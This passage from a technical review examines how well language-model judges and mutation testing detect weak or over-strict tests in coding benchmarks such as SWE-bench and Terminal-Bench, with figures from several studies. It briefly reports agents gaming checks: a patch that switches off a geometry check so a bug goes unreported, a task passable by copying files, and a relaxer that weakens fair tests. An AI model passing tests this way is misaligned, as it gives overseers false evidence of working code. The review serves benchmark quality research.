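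The mutation score is 3 / 4 = 75%. Counting the equivalent mutant would give 60%, and the judge's predictions imply 80%. A reader can easily misjudge the first mutant. The 2-day test can't distinguish multiplication from addition, because 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are both 4, though it appears to check the multiplication.

### Recognising equivalent mutants

Since no algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, testers have started using language models to look for them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, which writes mutants resembling past privacy bugs, checks them for equivalence with a judge built on Llama 3.1 70B, and then writes tests to catch them. The judge answers yes if a mutant and the original code would always do the same thing, and otherwise has to explain how they could behave differently.

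The team labelled 381 mutants by hand and found 137 equivalent ones. The judge recognised 65 of these, a recall of 47%, and 79% of the mutants it called equivalent really were, which is its precision. The team counted "unsure" answers as "equivalent". In 93 of the 381 mutants, the only change was a comment, which could mislead the judge by describing a bug that the code didn't contain. Precision rose to 95% and recall to 96% when the team removed added comments and treated mutants with unchanged code as equivalent without asking the judge. Foster and colleagues attribute these high figures to how obvious most of the mutants were, and don't claim that the judge is good at deciding equivalence.

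A judge that misses equivalent mutants does little harm in ACH. The system wastes some computing time trying to catch them, but it shows engineers only tests that have caught a mutant. In an audit of a test suite, each one it misses counts as evidence against the suite. By Meta's figures before the cleaning, 72 of the 277 mutants (26%) that the judge accepted as real changes were equivalent.

Shu and colleagues compared 13 models on Java and C mutants. Among the classifiers they trained on top of unmodified models, the best on Java reached an average precision of 96% and an average recall of 76%. Those averages weight equivalent and non-equivalent mutants equally. Given the class sizes, they imply that the classifier recognised 128 of the 249 equivalent mutants (51%) and never mistook a non-equivalent mutant for an equivalent one. It had also trained on other mutants of the same 19 programs,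 which probably helped. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself on labelled examples, gave better results. Prompting alone, which is how most judges work, did worse than fine-tuning, but the prompted models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now far out of date.

### Recognising what a suite already tests

A judge of test suites also has to notice when the tests miss a case. *E-Test* (Qiu, Di Grazia and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,975 scenarios, each consisting of a Java method, its tests and a new input. In one scenario, the method reads a network address. Its tests use only the older format, such as 127.0.0.1:1111, and the method fails on the new input, which is in the newer format.

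The model answers five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the new input similar to the existing tests?
2. Does it reach more lines or branches of the code?
3. Will the method work differently on it?
4. Will the result still be correct?
5. Will it reveal a bug?

The answers place the scenario in one of three classes: already tested, untested but handled correctly, or untested and failing. Random guessing gets an average F1 of 0.33 over the three classes. Models without extra training scored between 0.24 and 0.34, and letting them search the whole code base raised the best result to 0.39. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 0.55.

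These scores combine two tasks, because telling the second class from the third requires finding a bug as well as a gap in the tests. The published precision and recall allow a rough estimate of how well each model does the simpler task of spotting untested scenarios. The fine-tuned model flagged about 83% of the untested scenarios and 6% of the tested ones. GPT-4 Turbo without fine-tuning flagged tested scenarios more often than untested ones, at about 80% and 63%.

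The way Qiu and colleagues built the dataset may explain both results. They took the untested inputs from real bugs and the tested ones from EvoSuite, a test-generation tool. Inputs from such a tool can look odd, so an untuned model might mistake them for new ones, and a fine-tuned model might learn to recognise their style. The definition of "already tested" is also broad, because it includes any successful input that reaches no new branch of the code. By that definition, the delivery tests at 20 and 80 already cover an order of exactly 50, the only input that would expose the mutant with `>`.

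No published study seems to have compared a judge's rating of a suite's adequacy with the suite's mutation score. This is a serious gap, because the experiment would need human labels only to check for equivalent mutants. The closest work compares mutation scores with other measurements, and suggests that a suite's visible features are a poor guide to its mutation score. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found almost no relation between mutation score and coverage in suites written by models, with correlations of 0.11 for lines and 0.10 for branches (1 would be perfect). Most of the suites had nearly full coverage, so they differed little on that measure. Suites with more lines of test code tended to have lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.39). *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also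 found that the number of tests was a poor predictor of the mutation score. At Meta, 277 of the 571 tests that ACH produced caught a new mutant without covering any new line. A judge that favours long suites with high coverage would therefore often rate the wrong suites highly.

The mutation score is a single number, so it doesn't show which behaviours the tests leave unchecked. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 model-written tests for complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, only 35% of those that should have tried a missing (null) value did so, and only 24% of those that should have tried a negative number. Checks on error-handling code were weaker still, with a score of 0.10 out of 1. A useful judge would have to identify gaps like these, even if its overall rating matched the mutation score.

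### Wrong patches that passed approved tests

SWE-bench Verified can be used to check human approval of test suites, because coding agents have submitted thousands of patches (proposed code changes) that pass its approved suites. Any wrong patch among them shows that the tests missed a fault, just as a surviving mutant does. However, the annotators had mainly looked for over-strict tests, and OpenAI's auditing agents later under-reported weak ones.

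*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task and ran them on both the reference fix and the agents' patches. Whenever the results differed, two authors checked whether the original tests were too weak. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tasks were wrong. One task was to make a plotting library handle missing data in x and y. The original test has gaps in both, and one agent's patch passes it but crashes when only x has a gap.

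UTBoost also found 79 wrong patches that had passed because the benchmark's grading program misread the test logs, sometimes taking a line of description for the name of a test. A judge that reads only the tests could not have detected this. The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches includes patches that passed for either reason and covers a second collection of SWE-bench tasks.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined 877 passing patches from three agents. Running each project's full set of tests, instead of only the files that SWE-bench uses, exposed 68 of them (7.8%) as wrong. The study then introduced PatchDiff, which looks for differences between a patch and the reference fix:

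1. PatchDiff finds functions that the patch affects and that the developers' own tests call directly.
2. A model, GPT-4o mini, compares the two versions and writes tests meant to pass on one and fail on the other.
3. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions. It keeps the test only if one version passes every time and the other fails at least once.

It found a difference in 260 patches, or 29.6%. In one task, a geometry program reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The agent's patch stopped the false report by switching off the check under the setting that caused the problem, so the program accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

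The largest of these studies is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). It first generates tests for the lines of code connected with the reference fix. A model then writes mutants of that fix that are meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests. Three other model calls vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the fix, and a model writes further tests to catch the non-equivalent mutants that survive. The team ran the final suites on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, taken from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches (19.8%), and 251 of the 500 tasks had at least one rejected patch. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

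The mutants contributed more than the search for uncovered lines. The first generated tests rejected patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251. The weakness also appears in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, where the new tests rejected patches in 97 of 150 sampled tasks.

However, models can write bad tests too. The SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected these tests by hand before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding the 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or 15% of the patches. Yu and colleagues report an error rate of 10.6%, which is 53 out of all 500 tasks, but 53 also equals about a fifth of the number of tasks in which the new tests rejected any patch. Without the review, the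 attempt to repair weak tests would have created many over-strict ones.

They also report that their vote on equivalence matched human labels for 98 of 100 mutants. This figure is hard to interpret without the base rate, and they don't say how many of the 100 were equivalent. If only two were, a judge that never called any mutant equivalent would also match 98 labels.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, used mutation testing to find weaknesses in the tests for the same 500 tasks, without needing agents' patches. At least one mutant of the reference fix survived in 385 tasks, or 77%. Standard small edits survived in only 50 tasks, whereas mutants that a model wrote to pass the tests after reading them survived in 380. A suite could therefore have a high mutation score against standard mutants and still easily miss faults designed to get past it.

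The 77% probably overestimates the share of weak suites, because a model did the main screening for equivalent mutants. A firmer figure is 42%, or 211 tasks. For these, the team produced new tests that accept the reference fix, reject at least one surviving mutant and still pass when someone rewrites the fix without changing its behaviour. They also inspected 77 tasks by hand to see why mutants had survived. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs, as in the library example. In another 15, the tests skipped a path that the fix had changed, and in 13 they ran the right code but checked too little of the result.

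### When a difference is a defect

Running code can prove that two programs behave differently, but someone still has to decide which behaviour the task calls for, and the answer is often unclear. The PatchDiff study inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the reference fix, using the task description, the project's code and all the test results. It judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't tell whether the other 51 (66%) were correct.

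One of these 51 concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users tried to save a figure object to a file. The agent's patch drops the figure's link to its drawing area before saving and leaves it empty after loading, while the reference fix makes the link available again. The task description requires only that the crash stop, so both patches meet that requirement.

The study estimates that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, counting only the clearly wrong ones. If the unclear ones were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The 15% to 20% that SWE-ABS rejected is between these two figures, but it comes from a different group of agents. Some later papers don't separate clearly wrong patches from unclear ones. For example, Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% of patches that behaved differently as if all of them were incorrect.

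The same question arises in the opening example of the SWE-ABS paper. A Django task asks for code that passes a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Patches from twenty-five agents skip this step and fail a new test that uses a number as the password. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong. But the task, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a reviewer could reasonably call the new test too strict. Whether a judge was right to rate the original suite adequate therefore depends on whether the new test is fair, which running the code can't show.

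A project's maintainers are best placed to settle such questions, since they decide which changes to accept. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review in which four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects assessed 296 patches written by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. To measure their general strictness, they also assessed 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which their projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

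That is far more than the share of wrong patches in the other studies, because maintainers also reject code that works. They rejected patches for poor style and for not following the project's conventions, as well as for bugs and damage to other parts of the program. The agents also couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors normally would. METR's result is therefore not an estimate of how many test suites are weak. Validating a judge against maintainers' decisions would require the reason for each rejection, since no reasonable test suite would catch untidy code.

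## Finding tests that reject correct solutions

Running code can expose a weak test, but a failing patch doesn't show that a test is over-strict, because the patch may be wrong. *SWE-Duel* (2026) describes a contest in which one coding agent plants a bug in a project and writes a hidden test for it, and another agent tries to repair the bug. Two of the researchers examined 50 repairs that had failed only the hidden test. The bug was still there in 45, three were legitimate repairs, and two were unclear. The researchers had to read all 50 to find the legitimate repairs, two of which correctly refused an invalid login token but reported a different error from the one the test required.

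When a test contradicts the task description, it is sometimes possible to prove this formally. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) has a language model translate the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and then translate the tests separately. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies that no implementation could satisfy both. The method produced a proof for up to 51% of tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted. They audited 60 of the proofs by hand and found that 52 rested on faithful translations. But an over-strict test usually requires something the description doesn't mention, so there is no contradiction to prove and the method's correct verdict is "inconclusive".

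Aggarwal and Hu designed a judge for these silent cases and then checked its flags by running code. The judge rates how far a task's tests go beyond its description, which they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each score the task from 1 to 4, and the judge flags it only if both give it a 3 or a 4.

### The prompt applied to one task

The task django-16667 comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. One of Django's form elements lets visitors choose a date from separate menus for day, month and year. Slak reported in *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError* that a visitor could crash the page by submitting the year 1234567821345678. Python can't store a year that large in a date, so it raises an `OverflowError`, which Django did not handle. Slak didn't say what Django should return instead.

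Django already handled impossible dates such as 31 February, which raise a `ValueError`, by returning the submitted numbers as text. An obvious repair is to treat oversized numbers in the same way. The reference fix treats them separately. In simplified form:

```python
# Obvious repair: returns "1234567821345678-1-1"
except (ValueError, OverflowError):
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"

# Reference fix: returns "0-0-0"
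except ValueError:
    return f"{year}-{month}-{day}"
except OverflowError:
    return "0-0-0"
```

Both repairs stop the crash, but the tests require the exact text "0-0-0", so the obvious one fails.

When the judge considers whether every competent developer's fix would pass, the prompt tells it to ignore contrived fixes, and fixes that handle only the example in the description and leave the same bug in closely related inputs. The scale, in paraphrase, is:

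| Score | What the tests check | Example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the description states, almost word for word | Clearing a queue leaves items behind; the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | 2.5 rounds wrongly; the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices | The description asks for a clear error; the test requires one exact message |
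| 4 | How the author wrote the fix | Saving a user crashes; the test calls a private function directly |

For django-16667, the judge's list of requirements would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `value_from_datadict` handles the input | Settled | Slak names this function |
| An oversized number causes no crash | Settled | This is the reported problem |
| The form reports an invalid date | Settled by convention | Forms already reject impossible dates |
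| The function returns exactly "0-0-0" | Open | The description gives no return value |

The obvious repair is reasonable but violates the last requirement. One such requirement is enough for a flag, even if the judge expects most developers to choose what the tests require. The prompt assigns a 4 to tests that require a sentinel (a special value that stands for a missing or unusable answer), and "0-0-0" fits that description.

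Researchers disagree about whether the obvious repair is correct. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) call it wrong in *SWE-Proof* because it returns text that repeats the attacker's oversized year, which the form will then try to read as a date. When Claude Opus 4.8 made the same edit in two runs, they took this as a sign that the model systematically misread the task. However, they had access to the reference fix and the tests when they built their specification, and Slak's description doesn't include "0-0-0". Python's date parser also expects a four-digit year, so the form should reject the longer text too. Aggarwal and Hu count the task as over-strict because the obvious repair stops the crash and returns what the function already returns for other invalid dates.

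### Validation on tasks with known status

To measure the judge's errors, Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks that they already knew to be over-strict or sound. They assembled 344 from existing evidence:

- 112 over-strict tasks came from the original SWE-bench. All three of OpenAI's annotators had said that the tests might reject valid solutions, and had found the issue text clear.
- 75 over-strict tasks came from SWE-bench Pro. Another team had repaired them because their tests were too narrow, and the judge saw the versions from before the repair.
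- 157 sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All three annotators had passed the tests, and at least 90% of the 30 top-ranked coding agents had solved the task, with patches that differed from one another.

They developed the prompt on 138 of these tasks, fixed its wording and then scored the other 206 once. Their targets, set in advance, were a recall of at least 70% and a false-flag rate of at most 15%. The results on the 206 tasks were:

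| Judge | Recall, all | Recall, SWE-bench | Recall, Pro | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models must flag | 89% (100/112) | 97% (65/67) | 78% (35/45) | 4% (4/94) |
| Claude alone | 89% (100/112) | 97% (65/67) | 78% (35/45) | 4% (4/94) |
| GPT alone | 94% (105/112) | 97% (65/67) | 89% (40/45) | 18% (17/94) |

The pair easily met both targets. Recall was lower on Pro, where descriptions are longer and state more names and messages, so the judge treats more of what the tests check as specified in the description.

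Requiring Claude and GPT to agree gave the same counts on these 206 tasks as using Claude alone. Since the pair flags a task only when both models do, GPT must also have flagged every task that Claude flagged. On the 138 development tasks, the only effect of adding GPT to Claude was to lose one correct flag. Aggarwal and Hu write that requiring two models to agree removes most false flags with little loss of recall, which is true in comparison with GPT alone but not with Claude alone.

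Something similar is probably true of all of SWE-bench Verified. Both models flagged 117 of its 500 tasks, exactly one model flagged another 87, and their kappa was 0.61. These figures imply that one model flagged about 25% of the tasks and the other about 39%. If the lower figure is Claude's, as the validation suggests, requiring GPT to agree removed no more than about 20 of Claude's flags. Using both models is still a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know in advance which one flags too many tasks.

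The four false flags may not all be mistakes. In each case, both models identified a specific choice that the tests require and the description leaves open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. These tasks count as sound partly because nearly every leading agent passes them. But an agent can pass an over-strict test by guessing what the author chose, or by remembering it. OpenAI saw GPT-5.2 rely on memory in another Django task, where the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

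A more serious limitation is that the validation tasks are clear-cut. Annotators or engineers had singled out the tasks with over-strict tests, and the sound tasks had caused no problems for either annotators or agents. The two models disagreed on 9% of these tasks but on 17% of SWE-bench Verified as a whole, so an ordinary benchmark contains more borderline cases. No one has measured the judge's recall or false-flag rate on borderline cases.

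### Reruns, a shorter prompt and the reference fix

Running the same prompt again on the 138 development tasks changed recall and the false-flag rate by one task each, so a difference of one or two tasks between prompts could be chance.

With the one-paragraph prompt, the models found fewer over-strict tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from GPT, whose recall fell from 88% to 77%, while Claude's fell from 83% to 81%. Most of the tasks that the two models together no longer flagged were Pro tasks, where they found 16 of 30 instead of 22. Detailed instructions seem to matter most when the description is long and the model checks less carefully without them.

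Aggarwal and Hu also tried showing the judge the reference fix, which they normally withhold. The judge then flagged 65 of the 75 over-strict tasks, up from 61, and 3 of the 63 sound ones, up from 2. Five verdicts changed, about as many as the six that changed in the rerun, so neither difference is reliable. The two models agreed more often, with kappa rising from 0.78 to 0.87, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

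By contrast, the judge that Badertdinov and colleagues tested on issue texts found far fewer defects once it saw the fix and the tests. The difference may come from the questions the judges were given, because Aggarwal and Hu's prompt has the judge compare each requirement with the description and look for alternatives.

### How many tasks the judge flags

On the full benchmarks, the pair flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). Of the flagged tasks, 39 in Verified (33%) and 115 in Pro (45%) received the most severe score. The whole exercise, including validation, cost $94, or about 7 cents per task. The flag rates still need to be corrected for the judge's errors before they can be used to estimate prevalence.

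On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 31% of the top 30 agents solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for the other tasks. Part of this gap could arise because the judge flags hard tasks more often, so Aggarwal and Hu separated the tasks by the annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take:

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks flagged | Agents solving flagged tasks | Agents solving other tasks |
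|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 26 of 194 (13%) | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 65 of 261 (25%) | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 26 of 45 (58%) | 16% | 68% |

The gap is more than 50 points in every row. Agents usually fail even quick repairs if the judge has flagged the tests. This is consistent with the tests being too strict, but the judge might also be detecting some other source of difficulty that the time estimates don't capture.

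The Pro figure is less certain because the validation set contains no Pro tasks known to be sound, so the judge's false-flag rate on Pro is unknown. Other reviews suggest that the judge may flag too many tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro tasks are broken, counting every kind of defect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the same 731 tasks with the help of 23 engineers. It listed an unstated test requirement as the main defect in 141 tasks and a contradiction between instructions and tests in another 15. Even if the judge had flagged all 156, about 100 of its flags would be on tasks where this review recorded a different main defect or none. However, the standards differ, because the judge must flag a task if it can describe a single reasonable fix that would fail the tests, even if nobody is likely to write it.

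### Loosening the tests and grading again

The judge only reads text, so Aggarwal and Hu looked for a way to check its flags by running code. If a flagged test rejects correct fixes, some of the patches that failed it should be correct, and loosening only the disputed requirement should let those patches pass.

They started with the published patches of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, and kept those that had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no regression test. This gave 2,186 failed patches on 108 of the 117 flagged tasks. The experiment then had three stages:

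1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a "relaxer", edits the tests. It sees the task description, the tests, the reference fix and the judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. It may loosen only what the description leaves open, and it can decline if it thinks the tests are fair.
2. A program runs the edited tests. At least one fail-to-pass test must still fail on the unrepaired code, the reference fix must pass everything, and patches that solved the original task must still solve it. If a check fails, the relaxer sees the result and may try again, up to three attempts in total.
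3. The program runs the failed patches against the edited tests.

The relaxer declined 15 tasks and produced valid edits for the other 93, usually changing about 11 lines. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed after the edits. Patches for the 15 declined tasks counted as failures.

Django-11790 is one of the convincing cases among the flagged tasks. The username box on a login form had lost its maximum length. The test required the limit to be the number 255, but many agents stored it as the text "255", which produces the same web page. After the relaxer changed the test to check the page, 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed.

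But loosening any test will make more patches pass, including wrong ones. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the experiment on the tasks that neither model had flagged, 79 of which had suitable failed patches. In one version, they told the relaxer that the tests were fine but that it must loosen one requirement anyway. In a second version, they allowed it to decline. They also ran the second version on the flagged tasks, without giving the relaxer the judges' explanations.

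| Tasks | Relaxer's instructions | Tasks with valid edits | Failed patches that now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Explanations shown, may decline | 93 | 61% of 2,186 |
| 108 flagged | No explanations, may decline | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 unflagged | No explanations, must loosen something | 76 | 29% of 417 |
| 79 unflagged | No explanations, may decline | 0 | 0% of 417 |

The contrast between 49% and zero is the largest under identical instructions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude, the relaxer, was also one of the judges and had already scored all 79 unflagged tasks as fair, so leaving them unedited partly repeated its earlier scores. A relaxer from a different company would have made this a better test.

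Forced loosening largely avoids the problem because the relaxer has to edit the tests regardless of how it judges them. The difference between 61% and 29% is therefore better evidence that the judge identifies something real, but it is imprecise. Patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of patches, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 14 to 50 points. Among the unflagged tasks, five account for 96 of the 120 patches that passed after forced loosening. On the other 74, 8% of the patches that had failed passed after loosening.

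Both comparisons leave out the 87 tasks that only one model flagged, because Aggarwal and Hu used them to develop the relaxer's prompt. The experiment therefore compares clear cases, as the validation did.

### Whether the patches that now pass are correct

Aggarwal and Hu inspected some of the patches from those five unflagged tasks. In four tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered. The relaxer had weakened a fair test so much that wrong patches passed.

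The same thing may have happened on flagged tasks. The three validity checks show that the edited tests still detect the original bug and accept solutions that passed before, but not that they reject other wrong patches. In pylint-4661, for example, users wanted a code checker to stop storing its data in a folder directly under their home directory and to follow a standard that names `~/.local/share` as the place for data. The original test required a cache folder, and none of the 30 agents passed it. All 30 passed the edited test, which accepts almost any location whose path contains "pylint". It would accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the description supports.

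Other cases are harder to classify. In django-12308, the description proposes calling a particular function so that stored data appears as valid JSON. The original tests also try a value that JSON can't represent, and the proposed function crashes on it. The relaxer removed this check, and all 20 regraded patches passed. A reviewer could call them correct because they do what the description proposes, or incomplete because they crash on a value that the reference fix can display.

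Nobody has measured what share of the 1,331 patches are correct. If all of them were, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks, 28 of the agents would change rank, and the best score would rise from 79% to 88%. Aggarwal and Hu describe these gains as an upper limit. Engineers could estimate the share of correct patches by reviewing a random sample. They could also run the edited tests on patches known to be wrong, such as the mutants that Yu and colleagues wrote for the same benchmark, and discard any edit that lets a wrong patch pass.

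It is important to check tests on both correct and wrong patches, because tests can easily be good at rejecting wrong patches but bad at accepting correct ones, or the reverse. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured both in tests written by coding agents. One agent's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches, the most of any agent, but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. The study counts a patch as correct if it passes the official tests, which may themselves be too strict. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes loosening some tests and tightening others, then grading the same patches again. In one task, looser tests let three patches from Claude Opus 5.5 pass. In another, the original tests had checked only five of the error types in the description, and broader tests rejected a patch that had passed.

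Instead of loosening the tests, one can add the missing requirement to the instructions, as Dan and colleagues did. In one of their tasks, a security scanner has to report an application's name. Agents followed the instructions and reported the folder name, Sample.app, but the test required Sample, because the reference fix removes the .app ending. The engineers added this detail to the instructions. They accepted such a change only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, wrote a solution from the new instructions that passed the hidden tests.

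This method avoids the risk of weakening a fair test, and its check doesn't depend on the model that flagged the problem. However, one successful solution doesn't prove that the tests accept every correct one. The method also fails when the tests check how the reference fix happens to be written, because stating that in the instructions would give the solution away. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks.

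## Detecting planted defects and defects that authors later confirmed

A judge is hard to score when reviewers can't agree on whether the tests are at fault, as with Django's "0-0-0" task. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting defects in sound items, so that they know where the defects are. Others wait until a benchmark's maintainers repair it, then check whether a judge can find the repaired defects in the old version.

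### Planted errors in compiler tests

Sollenberger, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4VV*, planted errors in files that test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The files use OpenACC or OpenMP, two systems for spreading a calculation over many processors. The team left a random half of the files unchanged and damaged each of the others in one of five ways:

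- removing a memory allocation or garbling an OpenACC or OpenMP instruction
- removing an opening bracket
- using a variable that the file never declares
- replacing the whole file with random code that doesn't use OpenACC or OpenMP
- deleting the last bracketed block of code

The model deepseek-coder-33b, now long outdated, judged whether each file was a valid test. At first it saw only the code. In a later experiment on a new selection of files, it also saw the compiler's messages and the output of a run. The team then worked out what would happen if a file had to compile, run without an error and also satisfy the judge. The published counts give these rates:

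| Method | OpenACC recall | OpenACC false-flag rate | OpenMP recall | OpenMP false-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees code only | 25% (170/667) | 12% (82/668) | 42% (91/215) | 61% (132/216) |
| Judge also sees compiler and run output | 66% (589/891) | 8% (72/891) | 59% (88/148) | 7% (11/148) |
| File must compile, run and satisfy the judge | 82% (731/891) | 21% (187/891) | 93% (138/148) | 8% (12/148) |

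Given only the code, the judge missed three quarters of the damaged OpenACC files. On the OpenMP files it did worse than chance, because it flagged unchanged files more often than damaged ones.

Sollenberger and colleagues also measured the direction of the errors:

bias = (damaged files passed − unchanged files flagged) / all mistakes

A bias of 1 means that every mistake was too lenient, and −1 means that every mistake was too strict. For the code-only judge, the bias was (497 − 82) / 579 = 0.72 on OpenACC, so its mistakes were mostly too lenient. On OpenMP it was (124 − 132) / 256 = −0.03, which is close to zero because the judge made many mistakes of both kinds and they nearly cancelled out.

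Much of the improvement in the last row of the table came from the compiler. The full procedure rejected all 146 OpenACC files with a missing bracket, while the judge that could read the compiler's messages still passed 35 of them. Files with the last block deleted were harder to catch because they can still compile and run, perhaps without checking anything. This error is the most similar of the five to a weak test, and even the full procedure caught only 38 of the 176 OpenACC files that had it.

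### What planted errors can stand for

Planted errors are easy to make, and they give a separate recall figure for each kind of defect. They are useful for comparing two prompts or finding a kind of defect that the judge misses, such as the deleted blocks. They are much less useful for estimating how many real defects a judge would find. A missing bracket would make a benchmark file fail at once, so it would be fixed before publication. Published benchmarks contain the defects that their authors overlooked, often because they took something for granted and never wrote it down.

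The method also assumes that unchanged files are free of defects. Requiring files to compile and run raised the number of unchanged OpenACC files rejected from 72 to 187, so at least 115 of them failed to compile or ended with an error. The compiler may be at fault, since these files are designed to find compiler faults, but some of the tests may already have been defective.

Planting can also create defects that the researchers didn't intend. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) planted rule violations in records of financial agents' work. In the first version of the study, the answer key classed some of the judges' reports as harmless alternative readings, but those reports described a second real defect. With a corrected key and two known defects in each task, the judges reported exactly one defect in 62% to 100% of tasks, and both in at most 33%. A maintainer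 who repaired only what such a judge reported would usually leave at least one defect in the item.

### The Terminal-Bench repairs

Defects that maintainers have acknowledged are more realistic than planted ones. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Although people had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, the maintainers released a new version in May 2026 with repairs to 28 of them, or 31%. Their announcement, *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), gives three causes. In nine tasks, an external dependency, such as a download, had changed since publication. Eight tasks allowed too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For instance, the task query-optimize asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests expected output from a different system,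 Spark SQL.

*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes the maintainers' pipeline, which combined automated checks with a language-model judge. Users also reported many of the problems, and the company Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. The repair list therefore partly reflects what language models notice, so it may make any judge later scored against it look more accurate than it is. The repairs raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents).

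An earlier one-person audit of the same tasks, *every benchmark is broken* (2026), found a different kind of defect. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and had the model rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. The model gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The author felt able to assess 12 of these and found a real problem in 10. The lowest rating went to fix-git, where the agent has to recover lost changes to a website from the project's history and merge them. The finished files were also in a folder that the agent could read, and the tests compared only file contents, so an agent could pass by copying the files without merging anything. In one of the two false flags, the model had overlooked tests that covered the cases it thought were missing.

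The flaw in fix-git is a weak test, which doesn't fit any of the three causes in the announcement. A judge that reported it might get no credit when scored against the maintainers' list.

### Giving credit only for the right defect

Task Verification Bench, which *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces, turns such repairs into an exam for judges. It collects defects that benchmark authors acknowledged when they updated SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and gives the judge only the original files. It then scores the answer by root-cause match, which means that the judge gets credit only if it names the actual defect. For query-optimize, the two ways of scoring would work like this:

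| Judge's answer | Credit for any flag | Credit for root-cause match |
|---|---|---|
| Defective: the instructions ask for PostgreSQL, but the tests expect Spark SQL | Yes | Yes |
| Defective: the time limit is too short | Yes | No |
| Sound | No | No |

A maintainer who acted on the second answer would lengthen the time limit and leave the task broken. Suppose a judge reviews 40 defective tasks, flags 36 and names the right defect in 16. Its recall is 90% if any flag counts, but 40% if the flag must identify the root cause. A judge that made the same complaint about every task would have 100% recall if any flag counts.

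The gap in the real results was as large as 54 points. GPT-5.4, working in the coding agent Codex, reached a root-cause-matched recall of 35% to 60% on SWE-bench and two sets of Terminal-Bench tasks. The recall figures for SPICE, ExLabel and Aggarwal and Hu's judge count any flag on a defective task, so they may include flags raised for the wrong reason. Such flags are less likely for these judges because their task is narrower, mainly checking whether the tests reject correct solutions. But a judge can still flag the wrong requirement, and nobody has rescored these judges by root cause.

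The study found judges more useful for detecting defects visible in the text than defects in the infrastructure that runs the task. This seriously limits their use on a benchmark like Terminal-Bench, where many of the repairs were for changed downloads and tight resource limits.

It also found that more access can make a judge worse. An agent with access to the harness, the program that runs and grades tasks, can test whether a solution passes. A correct solution that fails is evidence against the benchmark, but GPT-5.4 tended to conclude that its own code was wrong. Gemini mostly avoided this mistake, and the choice of model mattered more than the pipeline's design.

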